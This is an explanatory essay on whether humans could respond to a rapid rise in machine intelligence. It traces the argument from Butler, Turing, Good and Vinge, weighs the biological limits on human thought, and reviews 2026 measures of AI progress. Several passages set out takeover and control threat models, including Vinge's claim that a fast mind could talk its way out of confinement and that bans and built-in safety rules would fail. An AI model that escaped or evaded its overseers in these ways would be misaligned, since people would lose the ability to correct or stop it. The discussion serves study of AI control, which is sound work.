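# Whether humans have any effective response to a rapid growth in machine intelligence

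## What is the argument that humans would have no effective response?

In December 2014 the British physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that humans might be unable to keep up with artificial intelligence (AI), computer systems that do work that otherwise requires human thought. Ahlstrom's *Stephen Hawking's warning on end of the human race is wrong* quotes the interview, in which Hawking expected a fully developed AI to "take off on its own, and re-design itself at an ever increasing rate". He continued: "Humans, who are limited by slow biological evolution, couldn't compete and would be superseded." He also said that full AI "could spell the end of the human race".

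Hawking had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a form of motor neurone disease, and spoke through a computer. *Is Stephen Hawking right?* (Dowe, 2014) recounts that the interview also touched on his new communication software, which predicted his next words from his earlier ones. He did not object to AI of that sort. After his death, an essay in The Conversation said that his deep concern was with superhuman systems, and that he thought less capable ones could help to end war, poverty and disease.

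He gave his reasons at more length in a later essay, *Will Artificial Intelligence Outsmart Us?* He wrote that no physical law stops particles from forming arrangements that compute better than those in human brains. Once an AI designs AI better than people can, it can improve itself without their help, and each improvement makes the next one easier and faster. This process is called an *intelligence explosion*. Its expected product is *superintelligence*, a system that far outperforms the best humans at almost all intellectual tasks. In September 2026, the CBS News article *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* reported a near-identical definition from a petition to halt work on superintelligence. No such system existed at the time.

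Hawking did not expect such a system to hate people. He compared humanity to ants on land that an engineer, with no ill will toward them, is about to flood for a hydroelectric scheme. He therefore wrote that people would need to make sure the computers' goals were aligned with their own. Researchers now use *alignment* to mean making an AI system's aims and conduct match what its makers or users intend.

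In January 2015 Hawking signed an open letter calling for research into AI's effects on society, and in his essay he urged researchers to build AI that people can control. He treated whether it "can be controlled at all" as an open question. The claim that humans would have *no* effective response goes further than he did and requires an extra premise.

### From Butler to Vinge

The contrast between fast machines and slow biology is older than the computer. The English writer Samuel Butler drew it in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a satirical letter of June 1863 to *The Press* of Christchurch, New Zealand. He wrote that machines were advancing with "gigantic strides" while animals and plants changed slowly, and that people were creating their own successors. Humans would become to machines what the horse and the dog are to humans, and might live quite comfortably, because the machines would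 still need people to feed, repair and reproduce them.

Butler proposed destroying every machine at once. If readers objected that this was impossible, he took it as proof that their servitude had already begun. The proposal was satirical, but it makes a serious point that people can become too dependent on a technology to give it up in practice, long before any machine has a mind.

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped to found computer science, applied the idea to machines that think. In a BBC broadcast of May 1951, he compared them with pigs and rats. Nobody worries that rats will overtake humanity, because people suppose it would take millions of years, but Turing thought a machine might do it within a thousand. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) excerpts another talk from about that time, in which Turing judged that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble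 powers" and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. Turing did mention a countermeasure, turning off the power at strategic moments, but said that even if it worked, the human species would feel greatly humbled.

The mechanism came from the British statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that human survival depended on building such a machine early. He defined it as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones again, and human intelligence "would be left far behind". Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile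 enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Meeting that condition is the whole problem of control, and the passage offers no method for doing so.

Two years later Ray Solomonoff, another early AI researcher, suggested that there might be little warning. In the passage that Dowe quotes, he expected researchers to go from having no practical experience with serious machine intelligence to having a very intelligent machine "a month or so later". They would then face all the dangers of inexperience at once.

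Vinge (1993) brought these arguments together in *The Coming Technological Singularity* and asked what people could do. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, used "singularity" to mean the point at which superhuman intelligence makes existing models of the future useless. He said he would be surprised if that intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He explained the speed of the change by comparing it with evolution. Natural selection works through trials in the world, whereas humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that run such experiments much faster still would open a gap as wide as the one between humans and other animals.

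Vinge then argued that the possible responses would all fail. Laws against building such machines would fail because every advance in automation brings such a large economic and military advantage that a ban only ensures that someone else builds them first. Physical confinement would fail because a mind that thinks a million times faster than its keepers would experience years in which to devise advice that would set it free. Safety rules inside the machine, if strict enough to work, would make it less capable than its unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the rivals.

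His most hopeful alternative was to raise human intelligence, which he called Intelligence Amplification. He thought this was probably an easier road to superhuman ability than pure AI, since evolution has already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind. He said a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test. He proposed human-computer teams at chess tournaments, better use of the internet as a joint human and machine tool, and direct links between brain and computer.

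Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would prove clearly safer than building a machine mind, but he admitted that it did not. Amplified individuals might become a sinister elite. Humans are also the product of millions of years of competitive evolution, so a mind built from nothing might be more benign. He was sure only that the proposals deserved attention and might give people more options.

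### The argument in premises

Put together, these ideas give an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

1. Machines can exceed human intelligence.
2. Once they do, they can improve quickly, because they can design their own successors.
3. Human thinking cannot improve at that pace.
4. A less intelligent party cannot control a more intelligent one.
5. Therefore humans would have no effective response.

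The premise about quick improvement contains two claims, that machines would go on improving and that they would do so fast. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers reconstructs Good's reasoning in separate steps, from human-level AI to AI above that level, and from there to AI roughly as far beyond humans as humans are beyond ants. Each step holds only if nothing stops intelligent systems from using their ability to design others. Chalmers allows "soon after" to mean years or decades. The speed matters because an explosion that takes thirty years leaves time for responses that one lasting a month would rule out.

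Hawking's BBC remarks contain the first three premises, which support only his claim that humans "couldn't compete". To compete with a machine, people would have to match its performance, but to control it they need only be able to correct or stop it when it matters, which may take far less ability. Someone who loses every game to a chess program can still close the program. Turing's power switch and Good's docile machine both rely on this difference. The conclusion that humans would have no effective response therefore depends on the fourth premise, which is a claim about what happens when the gap in ability grows very wide. The speed of computers and the slowness of evolution do not establish that premise.

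Control can also fail when the machine is not more intelligent than the people using it. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Norbert Wiener (1960), the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, argued that people may understand what a fast machine is doing only after it has finished, when their criticism is correct but too late to be useful. He gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The owner could have halted the line at any time in those six months, but he didn't know that he needed to.

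Here, an *effective response* is a measure that leaves humans able to correct or stop machine systems and is in place before those systems could prevent it. Butler's comfortable domestication fails the first condition, however kind the machines might be, because humans could not overrule them, just as a horse cannot overrule its owner. His campaign of destruction fails the second if it begins only after people depend on the machines for survival. The definition does not require humans to remain the most intelligent beings on Earth or to understand everything their machines do.

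Each of the main proposals denies or works around one of the premises, and some of them share a target.

| Response | What it involves | The premise at issue |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | Raising human mental ability by drugs, training or genetics | Denies that human thinking cannot keep pace |
| Brain-computer interfaces and whole brain emulation | Connecting brains to computers, or running a detailed model of a particular brain on one | Denies that human thinking cannot keep pace, by moving some or all of it off biological tissue |
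| Alignment and scalable oversight | Building AI whose aims match human intentions, and helping weaker judges, usually with other AI, to assess the work of stronger systems | Denies that the less intelligent party cannot control the more intelligent one |
| Containment | Restricting what a system can reach or affect, whatever its aims | Denies that the less intelligent party cannot control the more intelligent one |
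| Institutional control | Laws, company rules, inspections, treaties and limits on computing hardware | Works around the premise of quick improvement by slowing or halting development, and supports the other measures |

Humans could try to keep up with machine intelligence through augmentation and brain-computer links, or use alignment, oversight and containment to try to keep control of machines that surpass them. A slowdown doesn't refute any of the argument's premises by itself, but it can give people time to prepare another measure.

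### The objection that machines cannot match the human mind

Some of Hawking's critics rejected the argument's first premise. The fullest such reply is *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence*, a comment from Goldsmiths, University of London, whose author sat on the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. The author accepts that a runaway process would eventually follow if a program could realise every aspect of human mentality, but gives three reasons to think no program can.

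- *Understanding.* In the American philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment, a computer program answers questions about Chinese stories appropriately without understanding any of them. Computers, on this view, only ever appear to understand.
- *Consciousness.* If a robot had conscious sensations as it interacted with the world, the author argues, then countless consciousnesses would have to exist everywhere, even in a cup of tea. Anyone who finds that absurd must reject machine consciousness as well.
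- *Mathematical insight.* The Oxford mathematical physicist Roger Penrose argued that mathematicians reach many of their proofs by a process that no algorithm can reproduce.

The usual answer is that the argument is about how well a machine performs and does not require it to replicate the human mind. Hawking's essay uses "intelligence" in the sense common in AI research, as the ability to make good decisions, plans or inferences. Searle's thought experiment assumes that the machine succeeds in this sense, since the room produces good answers. A system that could out-plan and out-negotiate its operators would be just as hard to stop even if it understood and felt nothing.

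Penrose's argument is harder to set aside, because it does concern what machines can *do*. If it is right, there may be mathematical results that no computer can reach. But this would keep machines from outperforming humans only if they could not reach the same results another way, and if the missing ability decided the contests that affect control. Hawking's examples of those contests were financial markets, inventions, weapons and the manipulation of leaders. Vinge took Penrose and Searle seriously enough to describe a future in which they were right. In that future, computing hardware would become very powerful and then level off, because people could not automate the complex work of designing it.

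Ahlstrom made a looser version of the objection in 2014, arguing that creativity belongs to the human mind and that a chess computer cannot even do the work of a calculator. Wiener had already answered the point about creativity. By 1960, draughts programs that learned from their own games could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction, using tactics the programmers had not foreseen. The point about narrowness described the machines of 2014 fairly, but it has become less accurate as AI systems have taken on a wider range of work. Today's sceptics tend to argue that AI is still far from matching humans. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told CBS News in September 2026 that current systems are "nowhere near" the general capabilities of humans, while the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put superintelligence one to ten years away. If Mitchell is right,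 humans have longer to prepare, but that would not refute the first premise, which sets no date.

People would not necessarily be safe if this argument failed. The Goldsmiths author thinks that AI may threaten humanity's existence without ever surpassing human intelligence. The author expects the danger to come from autonomous weapons that are too crude to judge a situation and could escalate a confrontation with one another into catastrophe before anyone intervened.

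## How far does biology limit human thinking?

The third premise of the argument, that human thinking cannot improve as fast as machines can, depends on facts about the brain. Hawking mentioned only the slowness of evolution, but there are other limits. Nerve cells are slower than electronic components, working memory holds few items, the brain runs on little power, the skull restricts its size, and a brain takes about twenty years to mature. Some of these limits matter much more than others, and comparisons with computers exaggerate several of them.

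### Neurons and nerve fibres

*Minding the gap between artificial and biological computing paradigms* reports that the human brain has about 86 billion neurons, the cells that carry its electrical signals, and about 72 billion supporting cells called glia. According to *A neuroscientific hypothesis on the physical nature of consciousness*, between 11.5 and 16 billion of the neurons are in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer on which language and planning depend. The same source estimates that there are 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion synapses, the junctions between neurons.

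A neuron signals by firing brief electrical pulses, or spikes. Few neurons can sustain more than a few hundred spikes per second. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) puts the average in the mammalian cortex at only a few per second. A 3-gigahertz computer processor goes through three billion cycles per second.

Signals take longer to cross a larger brain. Spikes travel at about one metre a second along the thinnest fibres and at up to about 120 metres a second along the thickest. The fast fibres are coated in myelin, a fatty sheath that, as *The physiology of interoception and its adaptive role in consciousness* explains, raises the speed and efficiency of signals. Signals in an optical cable travel more than a million times faster than those in even the fastest fibres. A spike in one of these fibres would need most of a second to cross a building 100 metres long,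 so a brain of that size could not work as a tightly coordinated whole, but a data centre can. Paths also lengthen with brain size among mammals. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, reports a proposal that a small number of thick, fast fibres compensate for the extra distance. This would help to explain why brain rhythms keep similar speeds across species whose brains differ several thousandfold in volume.

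We cannot conclude from these ratios that a machine thinks millions of times faster than a person. One neuron may combine thousands of inputs before it fires, and billions of neurons work at once, while a single processor cycle completes only a few simple operations. People recognise a familiar object in about half a second, which leaves time for perhaps a hundred neural steps in sequence. In 1982 the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard contrasted this with programs of the time, which needed millions of steps for such tasks. To think a million times faster than its keepers, the mind Vinge imagined would need software that turned nearly all of the hardware advantage into faster thought.

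### Memory

Working memory holds the information a person is currently using. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller put its capacity at about seven items, and in 2001 Nelson Cowan lowered the estimate to about four for people who cannot rehearse or regroup the material. But an item can be large. A chess master sees a familiar formation of pieces as one item, so expertise lets a person hold more information in the same number of items. A computer can store billions of numbers exactly, and its owner can buy more memory.

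Long-term storage seems much less of a constraint. Zheng and Meister multiply 100 trillion synapses by about five bits each to get roughly 50 terabytes, which they call a vast overestimate because most combinations of connections would not make a working brain. They then estimate the most that could arrive through the senses. A person who memorised 10 bits every second for 100 years, without sleeping, would take in less than 4 gigabytes. On these figures, the brain can store far more than a person could learn in a lifetime, so the limit is how fast people learn. But the second estimate assumes that experience leaves no trace beyond what people can memorise deliberately, which is open to dispute.

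The greatest advantage of machine memory may be that it can be copied. An engineer can duplicate a trained AI model exactly and run thousands of copies at once. Nobody knows how to extract a person's knowledge from their synapses, so people have to pass it on by teaching.

### Energy, size and growth

Wang (2026) notes in *How does the brain do more with less energy?* that the brain supports perception, memory, thought and movement on about 20 watts. That is about a fifth of what the body uses at rest. A single high-end AI chip draws several hundred watts or more. The brain is therefore very energy-efficient, but a person cannot expand it the way a company can connect more chips.

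*Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain* makes the stronger claim that evolution has taken the brain's energy efficiency almost to the physical limit. Erasing a bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, known as the Landauer limit. The paper models the brain as a set of spherical groups of neurons and estimates this minimum at about 2.37 watts for a whole brain. The brain uses roughly 3 watts for computing and communication. Computers, by contrast, use about a billion times their minimum.

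The result depends heavily on what counts as a bit. At body temperature, 2.37 watts corresponds to nearly 10²¹ erased bits a second. Counting five bits for each spike at each synapse instead lowers the minimum power to less than a ten-thousandth of a watt, which leaves the brain much room for improvement. The paper calls its estimate a rough reference.

Skull size sets another limit. An adult human brain fills about 1,350 cubic centimetres, over three times the volume of a chimpanzee's. A larger head at birth would have more trouble passing through the mother's pelvis, although some anthropologists think the energy a mother can supply during pregnancy matters more. Volume is also a poor guide to intelligence. Neanderthals had brains at least as large as ours, and elephants have brains about three times as heavy.

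A human mind takes longer to develop than any machine. A child's brain reaches nearly its full size by about age seven, but the frontal regions that support planning keep maturing into the twenties, and a surgeon or physicist needs years of further training. Each new person has to go through this from the beginning.

Genes change even more slowly. A human generation lasts 25 to 30 years, so a century contains only about four. The ability to digest milk in adulthood, one of the clearest cases of strong recent selection in humans, took thousands of years to become common in northern Europe. Hawking was right about this limit, because unaided evolution will not change human brains on any timescale that matters for AI.

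### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister tried to measure how fast a whole person processes information. They conclude that human behaviour carries about 10 bits a second, while the senses take in about a billion.

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Ten bits therefore single out one possibility among 2¹⁰, or 1,024. A person's information rate at a task depends on how many different results they could produce in a given time and how likely each is, ignoring variations that don't affect the task.

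Their main example is a typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute, or two words a second. At five characters a word, that makes ten keystrokes a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit on average, as Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1951. The calculation is then:

2 words/second × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/second

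The last figure matters most. If all 26 letters and the space were equally likely, each keystroke would carry about 4.8 bits and the total would be 48. But typists rely on English being predictable, and they slow down sharply when typing random letters. Equivalently, Meister says in The Transmitter's *Explaining 'the largest unexplained number in brain science'* that the typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second. How hard the typist presses a key does not count, because it doesn't change the text.

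Zheng and Meister made no new experiments. They applied the same reasoning to records and published studies from the better part of a century, including these:

| Activity | Basis of the estimate | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 digits after five minutes of study | 4.9 |
| Playing the video game StarCraft | Actions of a professional player | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | About 2⁶⁵ arrangements in 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
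| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | About 2²²⁶ orders in 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
| Reading English | Reading speed over minutes | 28–45 |
| Speaking | Comparison of 17 languages | 39 |
| Recognising objects | Views of half a second | 30–50 |

Ten bits a second is therefore an order-of-magnitude estimate, and the figure depends on what one counts. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison* (2025) cites estimates for speech of about 39 bits a second at the level of sounds and about 13 at the level of words. Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016), in *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, found a capacity of 3 to 4 bits a second for selecting and prioritising information. Lam and Zénon (2021), in *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, found that the rate also rose with the difficulty of the task.

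The figure for the senses comes from the eye. One cone, a light-sensitive cell in the retina, can transmit about 270 bits a second, so six million cones can transmit about 1.6 billion. Rounding that to a billion and dividing by the ten bits a second a person uses for one task gives a ratio of 100 million, which Zheng and Meister consider perhaps the largest unexplained number in brain science. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because it sets the cones' capacity against a person's actual use. The retina discards much of the difference, and by the optic nerve the capacity has already fallen to 100 million bits a second or less.

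The low rate may arise because people pursue one train of thought at a time. Chess grandmasters, for example, examine possible lines of play one after another, although examining them all together would be a great advantage. Slow movement does not explain the rate, because champion Rubik's Cube solvers spend about as long inspecting the cube as solving it, so perception and movement seem to run at matching speeds. The limits of individual neurons do not explain it either, since one cortical neuron can transmit about 10 bits a second by itself.

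Zheng and Meister suggest that the earliest brains steered animals towards food, and that an animal, being in one place, can choose only one path. They do not know how the brain enforces the restriction, so Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory was guessing when he told Scientific American that perhaps "no amount of neural engineering" could bypass it.

Critics mainly object that the figure measures people's behavior and omits much of their brain activity. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that including the unconscious signals for standing and walking would give a "vastly higher bit rate", though he found the case for conscious tasks "pretty airtight". In 2025 he and J. Andrew Pruszynski published a reply in *Nature Neuroscience* titled "The brain works at more than 10 bits per second". *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* (Cook,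 2026) cites the reply as an example of the resistance to the estimate.

A rough calculation in Angle's *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* shows how much the measure omits. Describing posture alone takes about 465 bits a second, if 14 groups of joints have ten positions each and are sampled ten times a second. Angle writes for Paradromics, a brain-implant company with a commercial interest in high data rates, but the arithmetic is sound. He also points out that Hamlet's soliloquy "To be, or not to be" concerns a choice between two options, which counts as one bit under the strict measure, however much thought went into it.

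Jiang suggests the two sides can be reconciled if the measure captures how often people form and change high-level goals, such as which face of the cube to turn next, while trained movements, the senses and the body supply the rest. Jiang considers it an open empirical question whether a faster stream of plans or meanings runs inside the brain. Zheng and Meister's memory and cube tests separate perception from movement, but they too count only information that later shows in a result.

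The estimate is therefore best read as a limit on how fast people can absorb new facts and make choices, and it is little evidence of how deeply they can think. Comparing it with the speed of a home internet connection, as Zheng and Meister do, makes the human rate look worse than it is. A language model that wrote 100 words a second would score only 500 bits a second by the typist's measure, although its processors would perform trillions of operations in that time. That is still fifty times the human rate, a large lead that matters for human review of AI output. Zheng and Meister expect machines to work at thousands of bits a second. They compare humans in such environments to snails on a highway and advise them to stay out.

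Stopping a machine, however, takes one bit of information, which the owner of Wiener's bottle factory could easily have sent. The slow rate of human thought threatens control when people must notice a problem, understand it and choose a response before the machine has finished.

### Why evolution may have left few easy gains

If the brain has such limits, *Algernon's law* gives a reason to doubt that a drug or a small genetic change could remove them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, named the law after the mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, whose surgically raised intelligence soon collapses. The law holds that any simple, large improvement to human intelligence would be a net evolutionary disadvantage. If a simple mutation had made our ancestors much cleverer without any drawback, natural selection would probably have spread it already.

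Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg turned the same idea into a practical test in *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009). Anyone who proposes an enhancement should ask why humans have not already evolved it, and a good answer makes the proposal more plausible. One such answer is that food used to be scarcer. A 20-watt brain uses about 410 kilocalories a day. Doubling that might have starved a forager in a lean season, but most people in rich countries could supply the extra energy with one more meal.

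Evolution is also limited to materials that cells can produce, and it modifies existing bodies in small steps, each of which must leave an animal able to survive. No animal has metal nerves, and none could have evolved a wireless link to a computer. The law is therefore a stronger argument against a pill that adjusts existing brain chemistry than against electronics that do something new.

Selection favours traits that leave more descendants, but people may want mathematical talent even if it brings them fewer children. Zheng and Meister suggest that 10 bits a second was enough because our ancestors lived where the world changed slowly. If they are right, the rate reflects what survival required, and living tissue may be capable of more.

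The law is a presumption about changes that are both simple and large. It leaves open whether many small changes could add up to a large one.

### Are some truths beyond human minds?

A slow thinker with a poor memory can still reach the right answer with enough time and paper. A limit of kind would mean that humans could never understand some truths, however long they had, just as a dog will never understand what a prime number is.

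The physicist David Deutsch argues that biology sets no limit on what humans can in principle understand. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he calls people "universal explainers", drawing on the theory of computation. Given enough time and memory, a universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, and on his account it can simulate any physical system, including a brain. He holds that the human ability to create explanations is universal in a similar way. On this view, a superhuman mind could be faster than ours and have more memory, but it could not understand anything that we could not in principle understand too, and technology could give people the extra speed and memory.

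Deutsch's argument is weakest in the step from computing to understanding. Someone might carry out every step of a superhuman mind's reasoning without understanding why it works, as in Searle's Chinese Room. Deutsch also cites the success of science since the Enlightenment, but that record includes only questions that humans managed to ask and answer.

The philosopher Colin McGinn takes the opposite view. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), he calls a mind "cognitively closed" to anything it cannot form the concepts to understand. Monkeys cannot grasp the theory of electrons, and McGinn sees no reason why humans, who also evolved, should be able to understand everything. His main example is how the brain produces consciousness. He argues that we can observe our experiences by introspection and our brain tissue by examining it, but have no faculty that would show us the link between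 them. He thinks this link is natural but beyond our understanding.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett replied in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) that a monkey cannot even understand questions about electrons, whereas humans can state the problems they supposedly cannot solve. This weakens the comparison with monkeys, though someone who can ask a question may still be unable to understand the answer.

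If Deutsch is right, humans would not be like ants beside a superintelligence, because it could explain its plans and people could in principle check them. Humans might still be helpless, but only because checking could take too long. Reading a proof of ten billion words at 250 words a minute would take 76 years without a break. Mathematicians have already faced a mild form of this problem. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours suffice for any flat map by having a computer check well over a thousand cases, too many for anyone to verify comfortably by hand.

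If McGinn is right, a machine built differently from a brain might act on ideas that no human could follow, however long they had. That would support, but not prove, the fourth premise, that a less intelligent party cannot control a more intelligent one. Humans might be unable to explain consciousness and still understand power grids and weapons, and there may be ideas that machines cannot grasp either. People can also test whether a medicine works before they know why, and they can refuse to carry out a plan that nobody can explain.

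### What writing, tools and cooperation add

Human brains have changed little in size for at least 100,000 years, and writing is only about 5,000 years old. Nearly all the differences between a modern laboratory and a Stone Age camp therefore come from developments outside the brain, such as writing.

Writing things down reduces the load on working memory. Few people can multiply 4,786 by 3,592 in their heads, because the intermediate results overflow working memory. With pencil and paper, they need to hold only a digit or two at a time. Good notation also helps, since the same calculation is far harder in Roman numerals. Algebra turns problems that once needed ingenuity into routine steps, which computers can carry out. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a notebook on which someone constantly relies can be part of that person's memory in the full sense.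 The notebook makes the person more capable whether or not one accepts this argument.

By dividing labour, organisations can get around the limit on what one person can learn and do what none of their members could do alone. Adam Smith described a pin factory where ten workers made 48,000 pins a day by each doing a few steps, when a worker alone might not have made twenty. A 2015 paper on the mass of the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, listed more than 5,000 authors, none of whom could have built and run the experiments alone.

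Shared knowledge also lets people convey more through a slow channel. Jiang points out that a short sentence can convey a great deal because speaker and listener already share a language and a situation. A director who tells an experienced team to repeat yesterday's test with a new sample sends only a few bits but starts days of skilled work. The same would be true of a person directing a capable machine, if it interpreted the instruction correctly.

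Tools do not remove the basic limits of attention and learning. A larger library does not make anyone read faster, and members of a team still have to communicate by speech and text. Ten people form 45 pairs who may need to consult each other, and 100 people form 4,950. As knowledge grows, newcomers also have more to learn before they can add to it. Benjamin Jones's *The Burden of Knowledge and the Death of the Renaissance Man* (2009) found that inventors were making their first inventions later in life, specialising more narrowly and working in larger teams.

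Machines can use most of these aids too. Language models learn from the written record that humans built to overcome their own limits, and they can use calculators, databases and other programs. Culture and tools have raised human ability enormously, but they give people no lasting lead over systems that use the same tools and can copy what they learn.

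## How fast is machine intelligence growing, and how much time is left to respond?

Human brains will be much the same in 2050 as they are now, so the time people have to respond depends mainly on how fast machines improve. Machine intelligence has no agreed unit, so researchers track the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, their scores on standard tests, and the pace at which AI companies produce better models. All of these rose quickly in 2026, but the systems did much worse on real work than on tests.

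### Time horizons

The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems. A system's *time horizon* is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR times professionals on self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. AI agents, which are models equipped with tools and able to act over many steps, then attempt each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as:

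probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, H is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the probability of success is one half.

The horizon measures how difficult a task is, and an agent usually finishes several times faster than a person would. An agent's chance of success also varies between tasks near its horizon. GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

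METR's first data, from March 2025, showed the longest time horizons doubling about every seven months since 2019. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. The horizon grows about threefold in a year at the first rate and eightfold at the second.

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that its existing tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. A model that passes nearly every long task could have almost any horizon above that level. The long tasks were also the least well measured. In January, METR (2026) reported that it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest.

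Doublings of the time horizon also differ in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely changed between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth in earlier years may reflect this range of tasks with nearly constant difficulty.

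*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder set of tests that METR published on 20 November, with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that some abilities kept improving exponentially but that models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful.

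### From tests to real work

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines scores from many standard tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) cites Epoch's estimate that the leading models have improved by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index shows 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

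The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon at 80% success. At fourteen points a year, the time horizon would double about every 4.3 months, close to the figure for METR's own tests. The match is weak confirmation, since the rule comes from the models METR tested and both measures rely heavily on tasks whose answers a computer can check.

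Models do worse outside such tests. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on its index.

Naam collects figures that OpenAI and Google published about how their own researchers use AI. At 80% success, the models could handle tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he raised OpenAI's figure to account for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. The time horizons projected from the index were 33 times longer than OpenAI's. This is partly because METR times skilled people who are new to a task, while a company's own experts already know the code and may work up to ten times faster.

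At four months per doubling, a 33-fold gap is only about 20 months of progress. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the projections did. But OpenAI cautions that its staff may have given agents different tasks as the models improved. If those tasks were harder, success rates would understate the models' progress.

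OpenAI's figures show faster growth at lower success rates. According to its *Research acceleration*, the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that its agents finished on their own rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%. In October, agents finished four-to-eight-hour tasks more often than they had finished tasks half as long in March, which suggests that the length of task they can complete at this success rate more than doubled in seven months. Their ability to complete long tasks some of the time is improving faster than their ability to complete them dependably, and a company needs dependable agents before it can stop checking their work.

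### How much AI research AI does

The success of OpenAI's agents also varied by task, from 79% on tasks that involved monitoring a model's training to only 25% on those that involved writing code to run finished models. OpenAI's specialists said people had supplied most of the key ideas behind its recent models. One researcher who trains models thought he was still better than AI at judging which ideas deserved attention, but was not at all sure this would last.

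Anthropic reports a large rise in the amount of code its staff produce. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by June 2026 its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had in 2021–2025. More code need not mean equally faster research. If coding takes up a share f of the work, AI makes it s times faster, and the other work takes as long as before, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

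If coding is half the work and becomes eight times faster, the work as a whole speeds up by a factor of about 1.8. Even instant coding would only double the pace. In a discussion of an analysis by Thomas Kwa, one participant noted that if the other half of the work is a strict bottleneck and no code is wasted, the amount of code could not more than double either. An eightfold rise in code therefore suggests that staff have shifted towards work that code can do, or that much of the extra code adds little.

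Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes an 11-week METR study of Anthropic's internal data. METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it thought the true figure could be as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and it tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

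Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts by saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up risked giving other developers a roadmap for going faster (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

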